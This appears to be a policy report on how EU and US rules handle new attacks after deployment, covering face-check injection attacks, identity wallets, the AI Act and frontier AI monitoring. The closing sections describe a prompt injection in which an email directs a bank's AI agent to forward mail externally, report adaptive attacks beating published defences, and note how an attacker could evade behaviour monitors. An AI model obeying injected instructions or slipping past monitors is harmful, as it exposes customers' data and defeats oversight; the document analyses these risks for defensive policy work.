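The emergency route for critical vulnerabilities would suit a face check under attack. The fix might be to retrain the detector, which could change how well it detects masks and how many genuine users it rejects. A laboratory should measure those effects, but banks shouldn't have to keep using the vulnerable version in the meantime. Unlike the FDA's change control plans for medical AI, this route can cover a flaw that nobody foresaw.

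No patching procedure helps a product that can't be updated, such as most of the Infineon chips in which Roche found a flaw.

### Identity wallets bring the sign-up check into scope

A European Digital Identity Wallet is an app that holds a person's official identity data and lets them prove who they are online. By the end of 2027, eIDAS will require many private companies, including banks, to accept the wallet when a customer chooses to use it and the company must use strong authentication. Someone who fraudulently obtained a wallet in another person's name could then use it at one bank after another.

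An attacker trying to get an EU Digital Identity (EUDI) Wallet remotely may have to defeat face verification. According to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Implementing Act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding*, people can get a wallet remotely with an electronic identity at the "substantial" level of assurance if extra checks raise the overall level to "high". The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) understood the extra checks in the draft rules to mean an identity document or reference image and a biometric check.

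The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2981* (2024) sets certification rules that cover the sign-up process as well as the wallet app. Its register of 133 threats is explicitly not exhaustive and includes an attacker who bypasses remote identity proofing. A wallet provider would therefore find it hard to leave injection attacks out of a security target, as a vendor could under EUCC.

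Evaluators must also check the scope of any existing certificate or report before they rely on it, which directly addresses the problem of false assurance. If a wallet provider submitted a PAD report as evidence that its face check was secure, the evaluators would have to compare the report with the requirement. They would find that it didn't cover injection and would need other evidence or additional controls.

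A wallet's certificate lasts up to five years, provided that evaluators assess the wallet's vulnerabilities every two years. Each assessment must cover changes in the threats since the last one. Evaluators also check every year that the provider's processes for handling updates and vulnerabilities work. If the provider doesn't fix a vulnerability in good time, the certification body must cancel the certificate.

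For a qualified trust service provider, losing qualified status is the equivalent of losing a certificate. An independent body audits the provider at least every 24 months, and the national supervisor can order another audit at any time, at the provider's expense. If the supervisor finds a breach of the rules, it can set a deadline for fixing it and withdraw the provider's qualified status if the deadline is missed. The provider also has a financial reason to look for attacks, because it is liable for damage caused by breaking the rules unless it proves that it did not act intentionally or negligently.

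One rule for trust services could delay security fixes. A qualified provider must tell its supervisor at least a month before changing how it provides its service. If an urgent update to stop an attack on a face check counts as such a change, the provider would have to either delay the update or break the notice rule.

### A new injection attack on a wallet

Suppose a wallet passes its vulnerability assessment in January 2027. In March, someone releases a tool that gets injected video past the face check used for remote sign-up.

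1. The release doesn't automatically reopen anything. The next scheduled vulnerability assessment is in January 2029, 22 months later. However, a significant change in the threats is a recognised reason for a special evaluation, which either the wallet provider or the certification body can demand as soon as it hears of the tool.

2. Somebody has to find out that the tool works on this wallet. A researcher might report it, or the company running the face check might notice failed attempts. The yearly check in January 2028 would look at how the provider handles vulnerabilities, but it need not include an attack on the face check.

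3. Once the provider knows, it must notify the certification body without undue delay of any breach that is likely to affect the wallet's conformity. It must also notify vulnerabilities that meet criteria set by the national scheme. The duty to write an impact report, though, applies only to vulnerabilities in the wallet's software components. If an outside company runs the face check as a service, the provider could argue that it doesn't have to write one.

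4. If the certification body confirms that the breach affects conformity, it must suspend the certificate. If the breach makes the wallets unreliable, the member state must suspend both the issuing and the use of them, and tell affected users, the businesses that accept the wallet and the Commission.

5. The member state has three months from the suspension to put things right. If it can't, it must withdraw the wallets and revoke their validity, and the certification body must cancel the certificate.

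6. If the fix works, the wallets come back into use. Suppose that 20,000 people a month signed up remotely, that one in 1,000 was a fraudster, and that six months passed before the suspension. There would be 120 fraudulent wallets among 120,000. The member state could revoke those wallets, but the improved face check would not show which ones they were. Somebody would have to recheck the old sign-ups or wait for frauds to come to light.

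The assessment every two years is therefore mostly a backstop, and a quick response depends on the special evaluation in the first step. The law permits that evaluation but doesn't require it, so a certification body that missed the news of the tool, or thought it unimportant, could leave the matter until 2029.

Officials may also hesitate because the later steps are severe. The European Commission warns that cancelling a certificate could mean revoking every wallet in use, and tells certification bodies to consider it only if an unfixed vulnerability is likely to affect reliability significantly. In a country with a million wallets, 120 fraudulent ones are about one in 8,000. Stopping only remote sign-up would block new fraudsters without affecting existing users. But when a breach affects the wallets' reliability, the eIDAS text calls for suspending the use of existing wallets too.

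### Cost, too many alerts and leaked flaws

Most vendors should be able to meet the first reporting deadline, which falls 24 hours after they learn of the exploitation. It requires only an early warning, so they don't need to have found the cause or a fix by then. Companies may still find these duties expensive or impractical, and Marrs (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today*, asked whether businesses can report a cyberattack within 24 hours. A small vendor needs someone on duty at weekends who can recognise a reportable attack.

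Re-evaluation costs more, and few vendors could pay for a full test every time a new attack tool appears. EUCC limits the cost by letting laboratories reuse earlier results and test only what the threat affects. A certification body still has to judge which reports of new threats justify a re-assessment, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Authorities could also receive more reports than they can read. If vendors reported every injection attempt, one company could send thousands a month, judging by iProov's counts. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this because a manufacturer reports a vulnerability once, even if criminals exploit it 500 times. Blocked attempts would not normally show that anyone had exploited a vulnerability. Under the wallet rules, each national scheme sets its own threshold for notifying the certification body. If the threshold is too high, the certification body may miss the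 first signs of a new attack.

The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. A vendor often has no fix after 24 hours, so anyone who broke into the reporting system could use the early warnings as a list of products that attackers can currently break. The reports are not public, and according to the European Commission, a national response team can delay passing one on to other countries' teams in exceptional cases, on cybersecurity grounds. Under EUCC's stricter rule, a certification body that reports a vulnerability to the national authority must not include details of how to exploit it.

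These precautions reduce the damage from a leak, but criminals would still learn which product to attack from even a bare notice that a named face check is failing. Those already using the attack don't need the notice, though. If the vendor kept quiet until it had a fix, other banks with the same product would go on approving accounts without knowing that they needed a second check.

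## The EU AI Act before and after sale

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is classified as high-risk based on its intended purpose, regardless of how easy it is to attack. One route into this class covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. The other is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so Annex III doesn't cover an unlisted use until the Commission formally amends it.

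### A bank's face check is not high-risk

The biometrics entry covers remote biometric identification but leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces the wording in *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*. The Act calls such a check biometric verification and defines it as one-to-one, according to the annotated text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Comparing a selfie with the photo on a driving licence fits that definition.

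Recital 54, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, justifies regulating identification on the grounds that inaccurate systems can produce biased results and discrimination (Mishcon de Reya's copy). The legislators were evidently thinking more about cameras misidentifying innocent people than about banks wrongly approving fraudsters.

The Commission's examples support this reading. *Biometrics*, a page on its AI Act Service Desk help site, puts online bank logins and the onboarding of traders outside the high-risk class. The page doesn't name bank sign-ups, but they are very similar to both.

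Extra functions probably wouldn't turn the bank's check into remote identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement. If the bank also compared each applicant's face with a gallery of known fraudsters, the check would no longer be one-to-one, but an applicant taking a selfie would still be actively involved. For the same reason, the Service Desk doesn't count a stadium gate that checks for banned fans as remote identification.

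Credit scoring is a more promising route to high-risk classification. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, and the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision. A lender that fed the face-check score into its credit score might therefore make the face check high-risk. If the check only confirmed the applicant's identity before a separate credit assessment, it would probably count as a separate system. The credit entry also exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

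For an ordinary bank sign-up, then, the AI Act's monitoring and incident duties don't apply. Several other European laws do.

| Law | Who has duties | What it adds after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendors of software and devices | Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities |
| eIDAS and the wallet rules | Trust service and wallet providers | Audits, breach notices and repeat assessments |
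| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Reports of major IT incidents and regular security testing |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | Regular tests of security measures and notices of data breaches |

The European Banking Authority's guidelines on monitoring remote sign-up apply to banks as well.

A successful injection can go unreported under these laws. One fraudulent account is unlikely to be a major IT incident under DORA. It may not be a data breach either, because the fraudster submits stolen data to the bank and doesn't necessarily take any from it. None of the four laws clearly requires a bank or vendor to estimate how many injections succeed.

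### From design to CE marking

The AI Act's rules still show how the EU handles new attacks on AI it does class as high-risk. One example, adapted from CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), is a hiring tool that ranks job applicants and analyses their recorded videos. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both supported or contributed to the series. The Act calls the company that sells the tool the "provider" and the employer that uses it the "deployer".

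1. The provider builds the tool to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for running this work.

2. It can follow harmonised standards. If it does, authorities presume that the tool meets the requirements, but only as far as the standards cover them, as Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) shows.

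3. It carries out a conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, the provider checks its own documents and procedures, and no outside body takes part.

4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The marking can be digital if the product is only software.

The third step is stricter for biometric systems on the Annex III list. Providers can do the assessment themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must examine their quality management system and technical documentation. For systems used by police or migration authorities, a market surveillance authority does this instead. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product.

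No harmonised standard for the cybersecurity requirement exists yet, so providers of remote identification systems would currently need an outside assessment. Once the missing standards appear, providers could choose to assess themselves, which could reduce the number of independent checks on biometric AI.

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products. The provider can renew it for the same period after a re-assessment. By comparison, European identity wallets undergo a vulnerability assessment every two years. While the certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may test the AI system again during those audits.

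A buyer can tell whether a notified body took part, because the body's identification number follows the CE marking. The hiring tool's marking has no such number. It is based only on the provider's own declaration, and there is no certificate to suspend.

### The attacks that Article 15 names

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they perform. It then names attacks that are specific to AI, which the provider must address where appropriate:

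- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract information
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model

Article 15's list of attacks doesn't include injection. A synthetic face might count as model evasion, but a replayed genuine video need not cause any error in the face-matching model, because the face matches. The general duty before the list would still cover injection, because the attacker exploits a weakness in the path from the camera. The provider of a high-risk system therefore couldn't justify skipping injection tests just because Article 15 doesn't mention injection.

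Under Article 42, the provider can also rely on a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme. The system is then presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. If a camera system's security target listed only attacks with photos and masks, the presumption wouldn't cover injection attacks, and an authority that read the security target could still ask about them. A buyer who looked only at the CE marking wouldn't know that the certificate left them out.

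A 2026 amendment added a second shortcut. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The amendment's explanation limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, so what a pass proves again depends on the scope of a document.

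### Does a new attack reopen the assessment?

Suppose the hiring tool has been on sale for a year when a website starts selling a video filter that raises applicants' scores. Must the provider have the tool assessed again, even though it hasn't changed?

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines that as a change to the AI system after sale that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The filter changes what attackers can do but doesn't change the system, so at first sight it doesn't require a new assessment.

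The first of two textual replies relies on the Act's introduction. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* calls for a new assessment "whenever a change occurs" that may affect compliance, and that phrase doesn't limit the change to the system itself. But the recital's examples, a new operating system and a new software architecture, are both changes to the system, and a recital can help interpret an article but not replace its words.

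The other reply draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. As CERRE explains, one of the Guide's criteria for a substantial modification is that the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. A new attack can do both, but the Guide applies these criteria to products that somebody has modified, so a higher risk alone isn't enough.

CERRE gives a hospital example of what the definition can miss. One AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set its alarms after the operation. An update to the first can make the second less accurate, even if nobody changes the second. If the first system's provider planned the update in advance, it is possible that neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The hiring tool's case is harder still, because no system has been updated.

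The argument is therefore correct about new assessments, but the provider cannot ignore the filter, because several other duties apply to an unchanged high-risk system.

| Article | What triggers it | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Regular reviews and monitoring data | Provider | An updated risk analysis and, if needed, new safeguards |
| 20 | Reason to think that the system no longer complies | Provider | Immediate correction, disabling, withdrawal or recall, and notice to deployers |
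| 44 | A notified body's finding that the system no longer complies | Notified body | Suspension, restriction or withdrawal of the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem in time |
| 72 | Applies throughout the system's lifetime | Provider | Collection and analysis of data on performance |
| 73 | A serious incident | Provider | A report to the authorities and an investigation |
| 79 | Sufficient reason to see a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority | An evaluation and, if the system breaks the rules, an order to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most |

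Article 82 also lets the authority order a provider to remove a risk that its high-risk system presents, even if the system complies with the Act. A provider therefore couldn't avoid such an order just by showing that its original assessment was correct.

Article 79 applies to all AI systems, so an authority could in principle evaluate a bank's face check under it. But few of the Act's duties apply to such a check, so a breach would be hard to find, and Article 82 covers only high-risk systems.

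The main question for the hiring tool is whether the filter can make it non-compliant even though the tool itself has not changed. There is a good case that it can. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and Article 8 measures compliance against the generally acknowledged state of the art, which changes over time. A defence that was adequate when the provider sold the tool may no longer be adequate once anyone can buy the filter.

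The provider could reply that "appropriate" doesn't mean unbeatable, and that one successful trick proves little. Unlike the draft injection standard, the Act has no attack rating for deciding this, so the provider has to make the judgement itself, and it has a commercial reason to decide that nothing serious has happened.

If the provider accepts that the tool fails, Article 20 requires it to act immediately, perhaps by retraining the tool to recognise filtered videos. Retraining changes the system, so it could be a substantial modification and lead to a new assessment. That assessment would examine the repaired tool, after the period in which applicants could cheat. Because the tool is used for hiring, the provider would again carry out the assessment itself.

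The provider could avoid even that by including retraining against new kinds of manipulated video in the first assessment, with limits on what each new version may do. A change that the first assessment foresaw isn't a substantial modification. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A broad plan lets them release fixes quickly, as the FDA's change control plans do, but a vague one could allow changes that nobody had properly examined.

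The Blue Guide says that if a new assessment is necessary, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

### What the provider has to collect

Post-market monitoring under Article 72 is the provider's main way to learn about the filter. The provider must actively and systematically gather and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 72*, to check whether the system still meets the requirements, including those in Article 15. The provider also has to write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation.

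Monitoring data can come from deployers or other sources. Employers using the hiring tool must watch how it works, pass relevant information to the provider and keep, for at least six months, the automatic logs they control. A provider could also follow security research and look for websites selling ways to beat its tool. But Article 72 doesn't expressly mention new attacks, so a company that tracked only the tool's average accuracy might believe it was monitoring properly.

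Average accuracy could still look acceptable as more applicants used the filter. If 20 of 1,000 applicants used it and all of them got higher scores, the tool would still score the other 980 as before. To detect the effect, the provider would have to compare scores with later evidence, such as live interviews, or test the filter itself.

Six months of logs may also be too little to investigate fraud that surfaces late. The group in Shanghai could have been cheating face checks for up to three years. If an employer discovers fraud after eight months, it may have already deleted the records that would show how many other applicants cheated the same way. Keeping the logs longer would help an investigation but would also mean storing more personal data about honest applicants.

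Article 72's monitoring obligation also excludes sensitive operational data from law-enforcement deployers, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exemption is understandable, but police are natural customers for remote biometric identification, so a provider might not learn that suspects had found a way to avoid recognition.

The Act covers the hospital problem by requiring providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. The maker of the alarm system would therefore have reason to ask about updates to the risk scores its system uses. Banks can include monitoring of credit-scoring AI in the internal procedures that financial law already requires.

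The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that providers need the flexibility to suit monitoring to their own organisations. Flexibility is reasonable for details such as software and staffing, but authorities will find it hard to compare plans without common contents. The Commission could keep this flexibility but include a few questions that every provider should answer, such as how often it searches for new attacks, how many it has confirmed, and out of how many uses.

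### Is an undetected fraud a serious incident?

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

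The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Some providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model report to the Commission's AI Office instead.

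These deadlines resemble those for medical devices and are much longer than the 24 hours for an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act. Fifteen days may be enough to establish what happened in an injury, but a repeatable attack may harm many more people in that time. At 20 successful frauds a day, there would be 300 before the deadline.

If face verification were a high-risk use and a criminal used injection to borrow money in another person's name, the fraud would not have killed anyone or disrupted critical infrastructure, but the victim could argue that it caused serious harm to property. The Act doesn't say how large a financial loss must be to count as serious. In one of the Hong Kong cases, the fraudulent loans averaged HK$50,000. It is uncertain whether a regulator would count one such loan as serious harm, although hundreds of loans obtained through the same weakness would make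 a stronger case.

The fundamental-rights category might fit better, because data protection is a fundamental right and the fraudster has used the victim's face and identity. But misuse by a criminal doesn't prove that the bank or the vendor breached its obligations. An authority would probably need to show, for example, that the bank's security was inadequate under the GDPR. If another EU law already imposed equivalent reporting rules on the provider, the provider would have to report only this category under the AI Act.

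So a fraud can meet the definition of a serious incident even if nobody detects it, provided the harm is serious enough. But the reporting deadline runs from the day when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a bank sees only a normal approval, the deadline never starts to run for the bank or its vendor. Incident reporting can spread news of a known attack, but somebody has to find the first case by other means, such as random rechecks.

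Blocked attempts would normally fall outside the definition because they cause no harm, so authorities would not hear about a wave of failed attacks, even if it suggested that criminals were getting closer to succeeding.

### New dates and one standard

These duties have little practical effect yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply. The dates below come from the Official Journal, except the standard's date, which comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

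| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of the Parliament and the Council sign the amendment |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force, six days before the old start date |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard becomes applicable |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a template for monitoring plans are due |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start for Annex III uses |
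| 2 August 2028 | They start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, says that the Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 29 May. But the Official Journal records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, so "May" is probably a mistake for "June".

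The amendment postponed only the sections on classification, requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in a different chapter, which kept its start date of 2 August 2026. But monitoring and incident reporting are duties for high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems don't yet apply. The two duties are therefore formally in force but probably bind nobody until December 2027.

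The European bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the one published standard, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. Following it may help companies organise their work, but doesn't create a presumption that a product resists attacks, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) claimed that the standard "changes everything". A provider could have excellent procedures for handling complaints and still sell a hiring tool that a simple filter defeats.

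No second AI Act standard appears to have followed by early December. A standard published on 18 November supports a different law, as the European Commission announced in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. European Parliament Research reports that the remaining AI standards were still in development in October, after the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

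### The case for waiting, and its cost

The legislators' two main reasons for the delay were that the standards were late and that the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were also late. Without them, companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" cybersecurity meant, and authorities in different countries could have interpreted it differently.

The report's main case gives this argument some support, because a certificate based on an improvised test can mislead buyers as badly as one with a narrow scope. In August 2026, two notified bodies might both have certified systems under Article 15, one after seriously trying to break in and the other after only reading the documents. Buyers would have seen the same CE marking on both products.

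CERRE reports that the Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and guidance, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies can now plan, and slow work on the standards can't automatically postpone the law. But the cybersecurity standard could still be missing when the duties start in December 2027. The monitoring guidance is due only three months before then, which leaves little time to set up data collection with hundreds of customers.

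The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only postpones this problem. She puts the delay for Annex III uses at seventeen months, although it is sixteen by the official dates. If she is right about the burden, companies will face the same difficulty in 2027.

People who want stronger protection can also object that the delay may last far longer than sixteen months for some products. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's explanation, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit before 2 December 2027 can keep selling identical units without certification. The exemption has no end date for systems sold to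 private buyers.

This exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose the hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027 and the filter appears in 2029. The provider has no duty under the AI Act to monitor the tool or report incidents. Redesigning the tool to stop the filter may count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk rules at once, whereas leaving the flaw alone would keep the tool exempt. The Commission could reduce this problem by saying in its guidelines that a narrow security fix doesn't normally count as a significant design change.

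Delay is much easier to justify for assessments before sale than for monitoring afterwards. A laboratory needs an agreed method before its results mean much to a buyer, but a provider can record confirmed attacks and report serious harm without one. Legislators could have started the recording and reporting duties in August 2026 for Annex III systems and postponed the rest. The early reports would have been uneven, as the FDA's are, but they would have given the people writing the cybersecurity standard some evidence about which attacks to include.

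## Monitoring proposals for general-purpose and frontier AI

A face check does one job, so a laboratory can at least list the points where an attacker might interfere. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, does many jobs, and customers keep connecting it to new tools after its release. Governments and developers have begun to test and monitor the most capable of these models, known as frontier models, but their tests can also leave out an attack class that matters to buyers.

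### A stranger's email gives the orders

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text, to update customers' addresses from a shared mailbox. One email contains a prompt injection, in this case a sentence instructing the agent to forward the other emails to an outside address. The agent receives both the bank's instructions and the email as text, and it may follow the instruction in the email.

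Researchers described prompt injection in 2022, when most chatbots could only reply to the user, so a successful attack usually produced a silly or offensive answer. Prompt injection became a serious threat once models could read web pages and email and then send messages, change files or spend money. Biometric injection attacks, which bypass the camera, likewise mattered much more once people were signing up on their own phones.

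A developer's test report can therefore be accurate for a chatbot and of little use for an agent built on the same model. Even a test that includes prompt injection can understate the risk. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported on an agent that used one of Anthropic's models. The strongest attack from an existing public test succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have underestimated the strongest attack's success rate by a factor of more than seven. Developers have since replaced the model, so neither figure describes today's agents.

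In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported similar results for twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In their original tests, most of these defences had stopped almost every attack. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

### What frontier safety tests look for

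Most frontier AI policy is about larger disasters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed compulsory third-party tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A tester following that list would check whether a model could help someone break into a bank, but might never check whether the bank's own AI agent would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

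Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, but only for the four risks, and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A good argument for keeping the list short is that a government that could block a model for any fault could also block one because it disliked the developer.

A vendor could truthfully advertise an agent as built on a model that had passed independent safety tests, even if nobody had tried to hijack the agent. As with a PAD certificate, this could falsely reassure buyers who did not check what the tests covered.

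### Three sets of rules already adopted

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter gives developers of models that pose "systemic risk" a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for such models. Articles 72 and 73 of the Act cover high-risk systems instead. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and its duties are due to start in January 2027.

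| Question | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new look? | Material changes in the model, its tools or its use; serious incidents; usually every six months for the most capable models | A new or substantially modified model; a yearly review of the developer's safety framework | Much the same as in California |
| Who can see the problem? | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Mainly the developer, though employees and the public can report concerns | Mainly the developer |
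| Who must act? | The developer, which reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer, which reports critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer, which reports incidents within 72 hours |
| What happens to the certificate? | There is none, but the Commission can demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model | There is none, but the state can seek fines | There is none, but the state can seek fines |

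The EU code comes closest to dealing with the bank's agent, because it lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. Connecting a chatbot to a mailbox is such a change, but the bank makes the connection, and the developer may not know about it. The code's main risk categories, which are close to Amodei's, are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers have to look for other systemic risks too, but the theft of one bank's emails would hardly count as one.

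California's threshold is even higher. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the incidents developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe of this kind. If a prompt injection exposed the details of 10,000 bank customers but injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it under SB 53, although data protection laws might require the bank to do so.

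*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen authors, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, defends the general approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies check. The law should also produce evidence for later rules. That is a reasonable plan when nobody knows which rules would work, but the evidence will cover only what companies have to report. The report also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

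### Behaviour, misuse and incidents

Monitoring misuse means looking for users who ask a model for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers do much of this with classifiers, programs that flag or block suspicious requests. Misuse monitoring is a poor way to find a new kind of prompt injection, because the bank employee using the agent is innocent and the attacker may not even have an account with the developer.

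Classifiers can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. During such a gap, a low count of flagged requests could mean either that few people were trying to misuse the model or that the classifier was missing their requests.

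Monitoring the model's behaviour has a better chance of revealing a new attack class, because the monitor doesn't have to recognise the attack. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever an agent sends files to an address its user never mentioned, whether the instruction came from an email, a web page or a source nobody had thought of. However, an attacker could choose an action that looks normal for that agent, such as changing one customer's address to the attacker's own.

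Incident reports can also cover unknown attacks, but only if somebody notices the harm. If the agent forwards the mailbox and then finishes its work, the bank may see only a completed task. Customers might discover the theft months later without knowing where the thief got their details. A useful programme would therefore combine incident reports with behaviour monitoring and keep enough records to trace harm discovered late back to the session that caused it.

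Collecting those records intrudes on people's privacy. To watch an agent that reads a mailbox, the monitor has to process the same content as the agent, including emails from people who never agreed to use AI. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million sessions are hijacked, and that a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers would then open about 10,000 sessions that were not hijacked to find 90 attacks, or around 111 for each attack.

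The bank could reduce the intrusion by running the monitor on its own systems and sending the developer only confirmed attacks. The developer would then see less of the pattern across different banks, and 50 banks might each dismiss the same odd event. Deleting records quickly also protects customers, but it removes the evidence an investigator would need.

### Models that the developer cannot watch

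A developer can monitor a model only if it runs where the developer can see it. Some companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A bank can then run the agent on its own computers, which protects privacy because the emails don't have to leave the bank. But the developer sees none of the sessions and can't update the copies if someone finds a new attack. A user with some skill can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

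Nobody could update most of the Infineon chips either, but their owners had a reason to replace them. A criminal who has downloaded a model wants to keep it. A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery also achieves little if the developer can't discover them.

The bank or the cloud company that runs the copy would have to monitor for prompt injection. That could work, because the bank is the victim and wants to know about attacks. In cases of misuse, the person running the copy may be the criminal, so incident reports from victims and investigators are probably the main source of evidence.

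Amodei's proposal that a government could reverse a release would also fail for downloadable models, since withdrawing the official download wouldn't delete copies that people already had. Tests before release therefore matter more for these models than for others.

Open access helps testing because any researcher can attack a downloaded model without permission and repeat the same test on the same version a year later. Researchers who want to look inside a closed model have to negotiate with the company. A public body could run new prompt injection tests every month on the most popular downloadable models and publish the results.

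### Proposals for compulsory outside tests

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

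This plan would answer the four questions better than SB 53. Evaluators inside a company could see a problem before it became an incident, and under Amodei's earlier proposal the government could block or reverse a release. The plan is weaker on triggers for an attack such as prompt injection, because it focuses mainly on the arrival of a more capable model. In the bank example, the bank adds a mailbox without changing the model.

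Congress already had a bill on compulsory tests, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress.

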